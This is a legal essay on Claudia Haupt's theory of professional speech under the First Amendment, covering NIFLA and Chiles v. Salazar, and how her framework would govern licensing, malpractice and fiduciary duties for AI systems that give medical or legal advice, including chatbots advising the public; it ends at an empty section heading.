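# Claudia Haupt on AI advice and the First Amendment

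## Haupt's theory of professional speech and the Supreme Court's resistance to it

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. Doctors, lawyers, psychologists and accountants do much of their work by talking, and the states license them, discipline them and let clients sue them over what they say. Legal scholars use the term "professional speech" for advice that a professional gives a client or patient within a professional relationship, drawing on the profession's knowledge. They disagree about whether it needs its own free-speech doctrine.

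Claudia Haupt, a professor of law and political science at Northeastern University, argues that it does. She set out the theory in a 2016 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, defended it in several later papers, and has applied it to AI advice since 2018.

### The ordinary rules

Free-speech law distinguishes between content-based and viewpoint-based restrictions. A content-based rule applies to speech because of its subject. The constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, in *Conversion therapy and professional speech* (2026), gives the example of *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, in which a town allowed political signs to be large and stay up all election season but required signs with directions to events to be small and come down quickly. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the ordinance. A viewpoint-based rule singles out a particular opinion on a subject, as a ban on one party's signs would.

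In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court decision now central to the dispute over professional speech, Justice Neil Gorsuch restated the consequences of that sorting. A content-based rule normally faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The government rarely can. Viewpoint-based rules are even more suspect, and governments must nearly always avoid them. Most laws that do not involve speech face only rational-basis review, which requires a rational link to a legitimate aim. Restrictions on a few old categories of speech, such as fraud and defamation, are exempt from automatic strict scrutiny because courts have punished such speech for centuries.

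A prior restraint is a rule that makes people get the government's permission before they speak, and courts seldom allow one. Public discourse is speech addressed to the public. The First Amendment treats speakers in public discourse as equals and protects most false statements they make. For instance, a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable when readers of its mushroom encyclopedia ate the wrong mushrooms and damaged their livers.

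Haupt's theory is meant to explain why courts have never found that malpractice liability violates the First Amendment, even though all of the law of the professions looks unconstitutional under these rules. A licence is permission to speak, and a malpractice suit makes a speaker pay for the content of advice, often because it was false.

### Knowledge communities

In *Professional Speech*, Haupt starts from the difference in knowledge between professionals and their clients. Clients consult a professional because she knows things they do not, which also means they cannot judge the quality of her advice. Clients still decide for themselves whether to have an operation or bring a lawsuit, but they can decide sensibly only if the advice is accurate, complete and suited to their case.

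Haupt describes a profession as a knowledge community, a network of people who share knowledge through training and practice, work on similar problems and hold common standards for judging advice. Members disagree, but the shared standards limit how far they can disagree and still give professional advice. When a doctor or lawyer advises a client, she conveys the community's knowledge as well as speaking for herself.

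This gives professional speech three elements: it conveys a knowledge community's insights, a professional delivers it within a professional relationship, and its purpose is to advise. Each element excludes some kinds of speech. A federal appeals court treated the predictions of a fortune teller known as Psychic Sophie as professional speech because she gave clients personal advice. Haupt objects that Sophie belonged to no knowledge community. A dentist who tells the public that ordinary fillings are unsafe is taking part in public discourse, where he may freely contradict his profession. A doctor who urges a patient to vote for Obama is voicing a private opinion, even in the consulting room.

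Haupt then argues that the standard reasons for protecting speech apply to professional advice in an unusual form. The best known is the marketplace of ideas, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's notion that truth emerges from open competition. In her account, this competition takes place within the profession, through journals, conferences and peer review, rather than between doctor and patient, and its current result is today's standard of good advice. Autonomy matters for both parties, since the client needs sound information to decide for herself and the professional has an interest in advising as her profession's standards require.

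If advice is valuable because it is faithful to professional knowledge, the First Amendment should protect faithful advice from a legislature that wants to distort it. Haupt's leading example is a South Dakota law that required abortion providers to warn patients of an increased risk of suicide, a claim she regards as contrary to medical knowledge. Advice that falls below the profession's standard has no such claim to protection, and malpractice law may punish it. Haupt calls protection and liability two sides of the same coin because the profession's standard sets the limits of both. That standard can allow more than one answer, since tort law has long accepted advice that a "respectable minority" of the profession would defend.

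In *Marketplace of Malpractice* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Haupt and the legal scholar Robert Post illustrate professional liability with the example of a lawyer who draws up an invalid will. When the client sues, the lawyer cannot plead that all life is an experiment and that his will contributed to the search for truth, because the client wanted a will that worked.

On Haupt's theory, two ordinary First Amendment rules do not apply to professional advice. She argues in *Professional Speech and the Content-Neutrality Trap* (2017) and *The Limits of Professional Speech* (2018) that content neutrality cannot govern such advice, because its value lies in its content. A court hearing a malpractice case has to ask what the adviser said and whether competent colleagues would have said it. In *Licensing Knowledge* (2019), she argues that licensing escapes the ban on prior restraints for a related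 reason, which is that a licence serves the listener's interest in qualified advice by certifying that the speaker has the training the client relies on. *Unprofessional Advice* (2017) contrasts malpractice liability with public discourse, where no one pays damages for a false idea. Fiduciary duties show the same contrast, since an adviser owes legal duties of care and loyalty to a person who has placed trust in them, while strangers arguing in public owe each other no such duties.

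The theory relies heavily on the professions, and they have been wrong before. Haupt notes that the American Medical Association led the nineteenth-century campaign to make abortion a crime. She answers that professions revise their views by their own methods, and that legislatures and courts are less able to revise those views for them. She also limits deference to matters of expertise. A profession that wants to ban advertising gets no deference on that question, because it is an economic one. Doctors get none on questions of values, because medical training does not make them authorities on values.

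### *NIFLA* and the case against a separate doctrine

Rodney Smolla, a First Amendment scholar, argued in 2016 against any distinctive approach to professional speech. In his view, a state that wants to restrict what a licensed professional says must justify the restriction under the same constitutional rules that protect everyone else. The Supreme Court took a similar position in 2018.

*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra*, or *NIFLA*, concerned crisis pregnancy centres, which counsel women against abortion. California required licensed centres to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost contraception and abortion, and required unlicensed ones to disclose that they had no licence. A federal appeals court upheld the law, reasoning that the notices were professional speech. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Court had never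 recognised professional speech as a separate category, and he found no persuasive reason to exempt it from ordinary First Amendment principles. He accepted only two situations in which professionals' speech gets less protection, neither of which depends on the speaker being a professional: when a law requires them to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech, and when a law regulates conduct and burdens speech incidentally.

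Justice Thomas gave serious reasons for the Court's resistance. He pointed to governments that had manipulated what doctors tell patients in order to increase state power or suppress minorities, and to the many good-faith disagreements within professions. Giving professional speech weaker protection would let legislatures settle those disagreements by law.

Haupt agreed that the notices were not professional speech. Public funding and state licensing are not matters of medical expertise, so the notices fell outside her definition, and she thought the appeals court had stretched the idea too far. In her view, they belonged under the Court's existing rules on compelled disclosure, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). She called it incoherent for the Court to refuse to treat professional speech as a distinct type of speech. Thomas denied that it was distinct, yet took for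 granted that malpractice liability and informed consent (the doctor's duty to explain a treatment's risks and alternatives before the patient agrees to it) were constitutional. She argued that professional speech cannot be the same as all other speech and also be subject to different rules.

Haupt's objection is only half right. *NIFLA* did explain informed consent by tying the duty to speak to a physical act, since a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. But a lawyer's mistaken advice about a will is not tied to any physical act, and Haupt is right that the Court did not explain liability of that kind in 2018.

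### *Chiles v. Salazar*

The next case, on conversion therapy, involved no physical act. Conversion therapy aims to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. It once included electric shocks and now consists mainly of talk. By 2016 federal appeals courts had upheld bans on it for minors in California and New Jersey. One court classed talk therapy as conduct, and the other classed it as speech that the state could regulate. Haupt agreed with both results but not with the reasoning. She wrote that talk therapy is plainly speech, but that a therapist who offers conversion therapy departs from the knowledge of her profession and so cannot claim the protection given to professional speech. Haupt had reservations about writing the professional standard into a statute, because the profession's view may change while the statute does not.

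Colorado passed its own ban in 2019, forbidding licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, including by trying to change behaviour or reduce same-sex attraction. The law expressly allowed them to offer acceptance and support for a young person's "identity exploration" and to assist someone undergoing gender transition. A violation could bring a fine, probation or the loss of a licence. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who uses only talk therapy, sued. She said some of her young clients wanted help to reduce unwanted attractions or to feel at home in their bodies. She did not challenge the ban on physical techniques. The lower courts held that the law regulated professional conduct, so they applied rational-basis review and refused to block it.

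On 31 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one. Gorsuch reasoned that Chiles only speaks, and that calling her words a "treatment" does not turn them into conduct. In his view, the law regulated the content of her speech, and it was also viewpoint-based because she could help a gay client accept his orientation but could not help him try to change it. He reasoned that her licence did not change this analysis.

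Colorado answered that any burden on speech was incidental to regulating treatment. Gorsuch allowed that argument only when speech is bound up with separately unlawful conduct, as in an offer to sell contraband, or when a law has nothing to do with any message, as with a ban on outdoor fires that also applies to someone burning a flag. He found that Colorado's ban fit neither category, and the state had conceded that an unlicensed life coach could lawfully give the advice it forbade Chiles to give.

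Gorsuch also rejected the claim that states have always been free to punish substandard care delivered in words. He wrote that licensing laws traditionally set qualifications and did not regulate opinions, and that no state had a counsellor-licensing bill before 1976. Informed-consent rules, he added, accompany physical procedures. He distinguished malpractice law without casting doubt on it. A malpractice plaintiff must prove that the defendant's breach of duty caused an injury. Those requirements leave "breathing room" for protected speech, whereas Colorado could punish a counsellor for expressing a view that had harmed nobody. Malpractice law also sometimes lets a patient consent to unorthodox treatment, which Colorado's law did not.

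His sharpest argument was that professional views change over time. In 1952 the American Psychiatric Association's manual listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. Under Colorado's theory, a law at the time could have forbidden counsellors to affirm gay clients, and courts would probably have upheld it.

The example is as awkward for Haupt as it was for Colorado, because her theory ties protection to the profession's current view, which in 1952 would have left the affirming counsellor unprotected. She can reply that dissenters were free to publish, that the profession did reverse itself in 1973, and that tort law accepts views held by a respectable minority of the profession. None of that would have helped a client much in 1955, but the danger comes mostly from the statute. Courts can consider a shift in professional opinion when they decide a malpractice case, but not when they apply a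 ban with a fixed list of forbidden aims. Haupt herself had this worry about codification.

The Court held that the lower courts had applied too weak a test to Colorado's law, and it limited that holding to Chiles's talk therapy. It sent the case back without finally deciding whether the law must be struck down.

### What Kagan left open and what Jackson took from Haupt

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed that the law was viewpoint-based and added that a law banning therapy that affirms a minor's identity would fail in the same way. She wrote separately about rules that are content-based but viewpoint-neutral. Medical care involves speech, so its regulation often refers to what people say. The Court has sometimes relaxed its scrutiny of content-based rules when they raise no real fear that the state is suppressing ideas. Kagan said the same "may well be true" of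 viewpoint-neutral rules for doctors' and counsellors' offices, but left the question for another case.

How much room this gives the states depends on how many professional rules are neutral. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter, thought almost none are, because any standard of care requires favouring some advice over other advice. A state may forbid a dietician to tell an anorexic patient to eat less, for example, while allowing the opposite advice. Kagan replied that some of the laws Jackson listed as endangered are neutral. She has a point, since a rule that counsellors must write a treatment plan does not dictate what the plan should be. But such rules are peripheral to Haupt's theory, which is mainly about judging whether advice is competent. The room Kagan leaves the states may not extend to rules based on that judgement.

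Jackson's dissent brought the theory into the *United States Reports*. She read the dissent aloud from the bench, the first time a justice had done so that term, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court’s Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026). Her definition of "professional medical speech" closely follows Haupt's three elements and cites the 2016 article, along with work by Post and Daniel Halberstam. She cited Haupt again on the marketplace of ideas among medical professionals, and for the point that a clinician treating a patient is not free to choose her message as other speakers are.

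Haupt and Jackson disagree about doctrine. Haupt had argued for treating professional speech as a distinct category, with strong protection for sound advice. Jackson, bound by *NIFLA*, argued that Colorado's law needed no heightened scrutiny because it aimed to regulate treatment and restricted speech only incidentally. In a footnote, she kept part of the protection Haupt favored, saying that a treatment ban that departs substantially from medical consensus might be a pretext for silencing a view, and that courts should look for that. Under her approach, the South Dakota suicide warning could still be vulnerable to challenge.

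### Is malpractice law now in danger?

Jackson warned that the ruling might put speech-based treatment beyond the reach of licensing standards and even malpractice suits. Thirteen days after the decision, Haupt and Post extended that warning from therapists to all professional advisers in their Verfassungsblog essay. They pointed out that lawyers' work consists entirely of speech, so if the state may not regulate "speech as speech", it is hard to see how it may regulate lawyers. Licensing, discipline, malpractice liability and fiduciary duties all separate competent from incompetent advice, and Haupt and Post consider them all viewpoint-based limits. In their example of the invalid will, the client is Justice Gorsuch. They wrote that the law currently protects his expectations, but that his own opinion has put that protection in doubt.

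They also attribute the decision to the Court's hostility to LGBTQ rights, and Chemerinsky reads it similarly. That explanation doesn't fit Kagan and Sotomayor well, since both would also have struck down the opposite law.

Notice & Comment's *Chiles v. Salazar*, a post on the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, gives the best answer to the alarm, though it faults the Court for giving no weight to the fact that the ban covered only minors. It concludes that malpractice suits appear to survive and that licensing boards can apparently still discipline a therapist whose talk harms a particular patient. There is reason to prefer these tools under free-speech law, since a general rule tends to forbid more than the harm that prompted it, and the government can use it against views it dislikes. A malpractice plaintiff has to show only that this therapist should have seen that conversion therapy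 was wrong for this client, and that injury followed, not that the therapy is always harmful.

This answer works for the invalid will. As the client, Gorsuch could show a breach, a loss and a causal link between them, which is what he said malpractice law requires. Haupt and Post are more persuasive about the reasoning than about the result. "Breathing room" explains why malpractice suits do limited damage to speech, but not why a careless falsehood is actionable when a lawyer tells it to a client and protected when he prints it in a book. The natural explanation is the lawyer's relationship with the client, which the majority declined to treat as relevant. Chemerinsky adds that since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) the Court has applied the First Amendment to damages suits as well as to statutes. He overstates the case when he writes that civil liability for speech violates the Constitution,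 because *Sullivan* restricted libel awards without abolishing them. Still, a damages suit can be challenged under the First Amendment even when a private person brings it.

His other, practical objection is that a state should be able to prevent an injury instead of waiting for a lawsuit about it. The lawsuits will also be hard to win. As Notice & Comment explains, a conversion therapist may claim to belong to a recognised school of thought and ask the court to judge her by its standards. The plaintiff must then show that the therapy, and not the distress that led to it, caused the harm. Verdicts will vary with the jury. Malpractice insurers may partly curb the practice in the legislature's place, if they refuse to cover it or charge heavily for it.

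Professional discipline is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than malpractice law. Boards award no damages and need not prove causation, so they cannot rely as much on the features of malpractice law that reassured Gorsuch. A separate Colorado provision requires therapists to follow the standards their professional associations generally recognise, without naming any therapy or opinion. A board could already charge a conversion therapist under that provision, and the majority did not say whether the First Amendment would give her a defence.

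## Haupt's argument that AI advice should follow the rules for human professionals

Haupt first applied her theory to AI in 2018, in two short essays on doctors and algorithms. She developed the argument in *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* (2019), which covers all the professions, and *Artificial Professional Advice* (2019), which focuses on medicine. Both articles deal mainly with AI that professionals use when they advise clients or patients. Haupt wants to start from the existing legal rules for professional advice, keep the ones that still protect the client, and change the rest.

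### Balkin's premise

Haupt takes her premise from Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale. In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data*, Balkin (2016) warned against the "homunculus fallacy", the belief that a little person with good or bad intentions sits inside a program. In his view, people use programs to exercise power over other people, so the law should address the operators.

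Haupt retells Balkin's version of the Golem of Prague, a clay creature that a sixteenth-century rabbi made to protect the Jewish community. In this version nothing goes wrong, because the rabbi is righteous. Balkin concludes that when an algorithm does harm, the problem is usually the people who design it, decide when to use it and choose its data, which may reflect past injustices. Technology also mediates between people and can hide how they are dealing with one another.

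In a clinic, the patient depends on the doctor's advice whether or not the doctor consults software, so Haupt asks how much each technology changes the relationship between them. A video consultation barely changes it, and she regards a surgical robot as an addition to the surgeon's tools. A program that compares a patient's data with a threshold in medical guidelines changes it a little, but the doctor can trace the recommendation to the guideline and decide whether to follow it. With machine learning, the doctor may pass on a recommendation without knowing how the system reached it. Haupt thinks the greatest challenge comes from machine-learning systems that advise patients directly.

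### The free-speech argument

Haupt limits her argument to advice given within a professional relationship. She calls the question of whether AI output in general is protected speech "subject to debate" and cites, among others, Toni Massaro and Helen Norton, who argue that the usual reasons for protecting speech could extend to hypothetical machines that really think. In *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, she argues that the answer must "to some degree depend on the social context". She therefore leaves open what protection a political pamphlet written by a computer would have.

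Haupt bases her argument on the listener's interests. A patient has the same interest in accurate advice whether a human or an AI gives it, because bad advice can injure the patient either way. Haupt concludes that the First Amendment framework for human professionals should also govern AI advice within the professional relationship. The advice must meet the profession's standard, and if it does, the state should not alter its content just because the speaker is not human. Malpractice law may punish advice that falls below the standard, and the First Amendment provides no defence.

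Haupt's original theory relied partly on professionals' own interest in advising as their profession's standards require, which software does not have. The argument for AI therefore has to rest on the patient's interest, and on the doctor's when the doctor adopts the system's advice as her own. Those interests are probably enough to support it. Although Haupt writes of "the AI's speech", a doctor, clinic or patient could bring the claim, so a court would not have to decide whether a machine can have rights.

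She also considers the objection that much of what computers produce is conduct and so falls outside the First Amendment. She answers that human professionals raise the same problem, since the line between medical speech and the practice of medicine is sometimes unclear.

### One drug dose, three cases

Haupt gives no extended example, but a drug dose illustrates her rule. Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to tell patients how much of a blood thinner to take. Too little can allow a clot, and too much can cause bleeding.

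In the first case, the system recommends a dose that competent doctors would recommend. The legislature distrusts computers and forbids AI systems, but not doctors, from suggesting doses in the upper half of the accepted range. On Haupt's view, the state may not change sound advice in this way merely because a machine gave it. The state could still require a qualified doctor to supervise the system, because Haupt accepts rules about who is competent to advise.

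In the second case, the system recommends ten times the accepted dose of a blood thinner and the patient bleeds. If she sues for malpractice, the clinic cannot defend itself by claiming a right to express an unpopular opinion about the drug. She still has to prove her case, and will probably lose if a respectable minority of doctors would have defended the dose.

In the third case, a statute orders the system to warn every patient that the drug causes infertility, a claim the profession rejects. Haupt would protect the clinic, as she would protect doctors from having to give South Dakota's suicide warning. Haupt does not spell out a further reason to apply the same rule to software. If the First Amendment protected only the doctor's words, a legislature that could not make doctors give a false warning could require the clinic's software to give it.

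Her rule therefore limits how far legislatures can control the advice patients get from computers, without giving AI companies a general right to free speech.

### Licensing and discipline

Licensing certifies that human professionals are competent, and Haupt sees the same need to certify AI. She takes up a suggestion by the legal scholar Ryan Calo that the law might require a licence or certificate when AI does work for which a human would need special training. For now, she thinks the professional's own licence is enough as long as that professional supervises the system. But a doctor who does not understand the technology cannot supervise it. The American Bar Association already tells lawyers to keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. Critics say such rules are too vague about what competent use of AI requires.

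When AI gives advice without supervision, no doctor's licence provides assurance of its quality, so Haupt concludes that "the system itself ought to be subject to advance licensing." She does not describe the licensing test. It would have to differ from a medical board exam, because a developer can replace a model overnight. A regulator would need to license a particular version or retest the system after each significant change.

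Professional discipline is a worse fit, because a machine will not follow professional standards for fear of losing a licence, as a doctor may. Haupt considers disciplining the programmers instead, but thinks this makes less sense the more a system's errors come from what it has learned by itself. She wants the professions to discipline their own members for using AI incompetently. A lawyer, for instance, must exercise independent professional judgement, and some commentators think that blindly adopting a program's answer breaches that duty.

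Haupt may dismiss discipline too quickly. Discipline removes bad practitioners as well as deterring them, and a regulator that licenses a system could suspend it for every patient at once. Suspension would also matter to the company selling the system, though not to the system itself.

### Fiduciary duties

In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, Balkin (2014) had already proposed extending professionals' fiduciary duties to technology companies. He began with doctors, lawyers and accountants, who may not use a client's confidential information against her and generally have no First Amendment right to do so. By analogy, he argued that online companies holding sensitive personal data could be "information fiduciaries", with duties adjusted to the service they provide, so Facebook's duties could differ from a paediatrician's.

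Haupt thinks the analogy is unnecessary when the service itself is professional. In that setting, she argues, the duties that apply to AI are "simply those of professionals". Her example is Talkspace, an app that connects users with therapists. If a patient gets therapy through Talkspace, all of a therapist's ordinary duties should apply, including those about data.

The overdose case supports Haupt, because Balkin's proposal is mainly about what a company does with personal information. A clinic could keep a patient's records confidential and still recommend a dangerous dose, and the doctor's duty of care covers the dose. Balkin does not seem to disagree. Haupt reads him as accepting that information fiduciaries within a professional relationship owe the full professional duties.

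Lina Khan and David Pozen, in LPE Project's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that a fiduciary framework suits dominant platforms such as Facebook. Their doubts do not apply to a clinic, whose doctors already have fiduciary duties. William Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026), reports that Balkin's proposal never took hold in law. Marks would impose duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality on companies whose AI systems cultivate users' trust, but not every duty a doctor owes, because "a doctor bot is not a doctor". Haupt's insistence on all of a doctor's duties is easiest to defend where a doctor has accepted the patient.

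### Malpractice and informed consent

Malpractice law generally compares a doctor's care with what is customary in the profession. A doctor who departs from custom to follow a new AI system therefore takes a legal risk, and Haupt cites criticism that this discourages innovation. She still expects tort law to handle AI, as it has handled earlier technologies. For more autonomous systems, she suggests product liability, under which a court may ask whether a product was as safe as consumers expect, or weigh its risks against its usefulness.

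*Artificial Professional Advice* also considers the problem that a machine-learning system's recommendation may be impossible to explain. Haupt points out that doctors already use treatments they cannot fully explain. She quotes a researcher on Sepsis Watch, a Duke University Hospital system that assesses patients' risk of sepsis, as saying that the human body is a black box too. Once a treatment is customary, that status shields the doctor who uses it, even if no one knows quite why it works.

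In the overdose case, that shield could protect a doctor who passed on a wrong dose. If doctors commonly relied on dosing systems, she might be liable only if she should have noticed the error. Otherwise, the patient would have to sue the clinic or the manufacturer on some other ground. Haupt's rule removes a constitutional defence but does not ensure that the patient is compensated.

Haupt tentatively raises the possibility of a special informed-consent requirement that would vary with the technology. She quotes the health-law scholar Nicholson Price, who finds it hard to say what "informed" means when nobody knows how a recommendation came about. Price thinks reasonable patients might not consider this opacity important, since doctors don't have to tell them how strong the trial evidence is for most treatments. But a patient might care a good deal whether a doctor had checked the dose,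 and that would be easy to tell her.

### State regulation by profession

Haupt prefers to leave AI advice to the states, which already license professionals and make most malpractice law, rather than to a federal AI agency, as some scholars have proposed. She accepts that this could produce fifty sets of rules, but notes that the professions have dealt with this problem before. Medical malpractice law has largely moved from local standards of care to a national one, and states use a multistate bar exam while still licensing their own lawyers.

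She also answers the objection that federal regulators would have more expertise. Those who raise it usually mean expertise in AI, but judging a dose recommendation requires expertise in medicine. Proposals for a federal agency also tend to focus on how companies develop AI, while Haupt is concerned with its use in a particular relationship. She also objects to relying on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because its authority over medical devices would not cover legal or financial advice.

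Haupt's approach works well for judging advice but less well for testing the system that produces it. If clinics in every state use the same model, fifty medical boards would have to repeat the same technical tests or trust one another's results. A federal body could do the testing and leave the standard of care to the states, which would keep most of what Haupt wants.

### When the professional is no longer human

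In *Artificial Professional Advice*, Haupt stipulates that AI does not entirely replace human doctors "(for now)", so the professional is still a person who holds the licence, owes the fiduciary duties and can be sued. In *Asking the Right Questions*, Haupt (2024) still took this view of chatbots that doctors use. The doctor filters the chatbot's output through her own judgement, and the patient should trust the doctor.

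Utah has since tested the stipulation by becoming the first US state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). State and federal laws do not technically allow this, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah's medical licensing board wants the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to end the programme, arguing that only licensed doctors can prescribe and renew medicine, Law360 reports.

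Renewing a prescription is more an act than advice, so the programme does not directly test Haupt's free-speech argument. It shows that a state may remove the doctor before it has decided how to license the AI. It also complicates her preference for state regulation, since two bodies in the same state disagree about who should decide. Her emphasis on medical expertise supports the board's position. But that position also protects doctors' work from competition, and Haupt gives professions no deference on economic questions.

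The stipulation can also fail when a doctor is still involved. Haupt describes "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily. She cites research finding that cancer-detection software for radiologists improved the work of weaker readers on fairly easy cases but could make experts worse on difficult ones. She also expects the main gap in knowledge to shift to the one between the AI and the client. A doctor who knows less than the system and usually approves its recommendations can still be sued, but it is less clear that the doctor's judgement adds anything to the advice.

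### When the AI is better than the doctor

Haupt asks what should happen to the standard of care when AI becomes better than doctors at diagnosis. The question was already practical in 2019, when she cited evidence that deep-learning systems had in many cases outperformed individual clinicians at reading medical images. Neither article settles on a standard, and *Artificial Professional Advice* leaves the question to the ordinary development of tort law. A 2024 draft of the American Law Institute's restatement of medical malpractice law cites that article, according to Haupt's CV (2026).

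Haupt finds some reassurance in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which a court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them. The case shows that a court can hold an industry to a higher standard than its usual practice. It is less reassuring for medicine, where courts have traditionally deferred more to custom.

An AI system could perform far below its own ability and still meet a standard based on what doctors customarily do. But if the standard rises to what the best systems can do, doctors take a legal risk whenever they overrule one. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau, whom Haupt cites, warn that tort law could in this way push doctors to rely too heavily on machine learning. Her framework depends on human supervision, which would then become a formality.

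Her free-speech rule has a related problem, because she uses "accurate" to mean consistent with the profession's knowledge. Suppose the dosing system finds, from millions of records, that some patients do better on a dose that no doctor yet recommends. If the finding is right and the patient recovers, there is no injury and so no malpractice claim. But a state could forbid the advice, and Haupt's theory would not protect it. The respectable-minority rule would not help either, because no doctors hold the view yet.

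Haupt could reply that an AI system's new finding should go through trials and journals before it reaches patients, as a human doctor's would. That is sensible for drug doses, and it can work even if the system is opaque, because researchers can test whether patients do better on a dose without knowing how the system chose it. The profession could then accept the system as a whole, based on its record, without agreeing with each recommendation. "Accurate" advice would come to include whatever a validated system recommends, within the limits of the trials, and the profession's main task would be to decide which systems to trust.

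## Chatbots that advise the public with no professional involved

Haupt's rule for AI depends on a professional relationship. In the three clinic cases, a doctor had accepted the patient, so the doctor owed her competent advice before the software produced any. A person who asks ChatGPT about a drug at home has no such doctor, and a general chatbot might not form a professional relationship with anyone. Haupt noted this gap in 2019, writing in the abstract of *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* that the legal regime that secures good professional advice "does not exist when AI gives professional advice".

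The gap mattered less then because she was writing mainly about AI as a tool for professionals, not as an independent adviser. By January 2026 more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI figures in Axios' *The era of Doctor AI is already here* (2026). One in four of its roughly 800 million regular users asked about health every week. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Axios that people too often use it "as an expert and not as an assistant". Many of those questions will be harmless requests to explain a word, but OpenAI also offers ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records and ask about their own lab results.

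### The Dr. Oz paradox

Before chatbots became popular, Haupt studied a similar legal gap for doctors who advise the public. One study found that half of the medical advice broadcast by Mehmet Oz, a heart surgeon who became famous on television, was baseless or wrong. *The Dr. Oz Paradox* (Haupt, 2022) asks why the law punishes bad advice to one patient but permits it to millions of viewers. A Colorado court, for example, rejected a malpractice claim over advice that a dentist gave on television.

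In *Pseudoprofessional Advice* (2023), Haupt coined the title term for advice that licensed professionals give outside a professional relationship and that contradicts their profession's knowledge. The usual reason for protecting such advice is that democracy requires speakers in public discourse to be equals. Haupt thinks that assumption fails here because a doctor knows more than her audience wherever she speaks, and her audience knows from her licence that the state has vouched for her. By contrast, people who follow the football player Tom Brady's diet do so because he is a great athlete, not because they take him for a medical expert.

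A viewer is in some ways worse off than a patient, who usually knows that she has entered a professional relationship. The viewer may not realise that the doctor on the screen has no duty to follow professional standards. Haupt adds that the harm is greatest for people who cannot get a doctor's advice and have to rely on whatever is free.

Haupt considers three remedies and rejects two. Tort liability is a poor fit because a professional's duty of care normally exists only within the professional relationship, and courts are reluctant to create a duty to the whole community. Causation is also hard to prove once advice has spread through social media. Damages would compensate a few plaintiffs without repairing the harm to public health, and courts would have to rule on medical questions while the evidence was still changing.

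The traditional free-speech remedy for falsehood is more speech to correct it. Haupt thinks the pandemic showed how easily misinformation drowns out expertise. The Food and Drug Administration tweeted "You are not a horse" to discourage people from taking ivermectin, a deworming drug, but she doubts that official messages can compete with so much viral misinformation. She favours wider access to doctors and lawyers for its own sake, though it would not stop a licensed doctor from misleading the public.

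That leaves professional discipline, which Haupt supports. A licensing board can act before anyone is hurt, and its members can judge whether a question is settled or still open within the profession. A doctor who loses her licence may still express her opinion, but not as a licensed doctor. In 2021, the Federation of State Medical Boards warned that doctors who spread misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines risked their licences. Legislators in at least fourteen states responded with bills against boards that threatened such discipline.

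Haupt admits that dissent is the hardest problem for her proposal. A doctor whose views are ahead of her profession's cannot press them on patients, so she must be able to argue for them elsewhere. The legal scholar Carl Coleman, whom Haupt cites, argues that punishing doctors for public statements would almost certainly be unconstitutional unless they lied knowingly or recklessly. Haupt accepts this as a description of current law but argues that the law is incoherent. She is therefore proposing a change in doctrine, which *Chiles* has probably made less likely. If a state needs a very strong reason to discipline a counsellor for what she says to her own client, it will almost certainly need one at least as strong to discipline her for what she says on television.

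### Blocher's response

In *Autonomy and Disciplinarity* (2023), Joseph Blocher, a law professor at Duke, supports discipline and argues for tying it even less closely to harm. He compares Haupt's problem with its converse, professional practice without a licence. Someone who practises law without a licence cannot defend himself by showing that his advice was sound, that it helped the client or that the client ignored it. Blocher thinks the same principle could apply to a licensed doctor who promotes a quack cure, so that the board could discipline her for departing from professional standards even if nobody followed her advice.

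In *Chiles*, Gorsuch counted it against Colorado's law that it allowed discipline without proof of harm. Blocher's principle is easier to defend for unlicensed practice, because the offence is acting without a qualification, not holding the wrong opinion.

He also argues that a judge or other legal decision-maker has the final say on whether speech belongs to professional practice or to public discourse, because the category depends on social roles that no individual controls. A speaker can influence the decision by leaving the profession, adding a disclaimer or choosing a television studio over a consulting room. But she cannot settle it by declaration, just as a publisher cannot make a book lawful by announcing that it is not obscene.

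### No licence to lose

Haupt's remedy cannot apply to a chatbot, because a chatbot has no licence. She also cannot easily replace the licence with some other sign of expertise. She considers regulating everyone with a medical or law degree but rejects the idea as too broad, partly because a person who gets a licence has chosen to accept the profession's duties. A chatbot has made no such choice, even if it can pass the medical licensing exam.

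Chatbots fit neither of Haupt's categories of public speaker. A chatbot has far more medical information than most of the people who consult it, as Oz does, but like Brady it has no state certificate to justify their reliance. Her argument for regulating Oz depends on both the knowledge and the certificate.

Haupt's reasons for rejecting the other two remedies also apply differently to chatbots. She doubted tort law largely because televised advice reaches an unknown audience and spreads in ways nobody can trace. A chatbot conversation has one user and leaves a written record, so it is much easier to show what the user read before acting. This makes tort law look more suitable for chatbots than it did for Oz. Countering bad advice with more speech looks even less suitable, since no rival expert can correct an answer that only one person sees.

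### The JAMA articles

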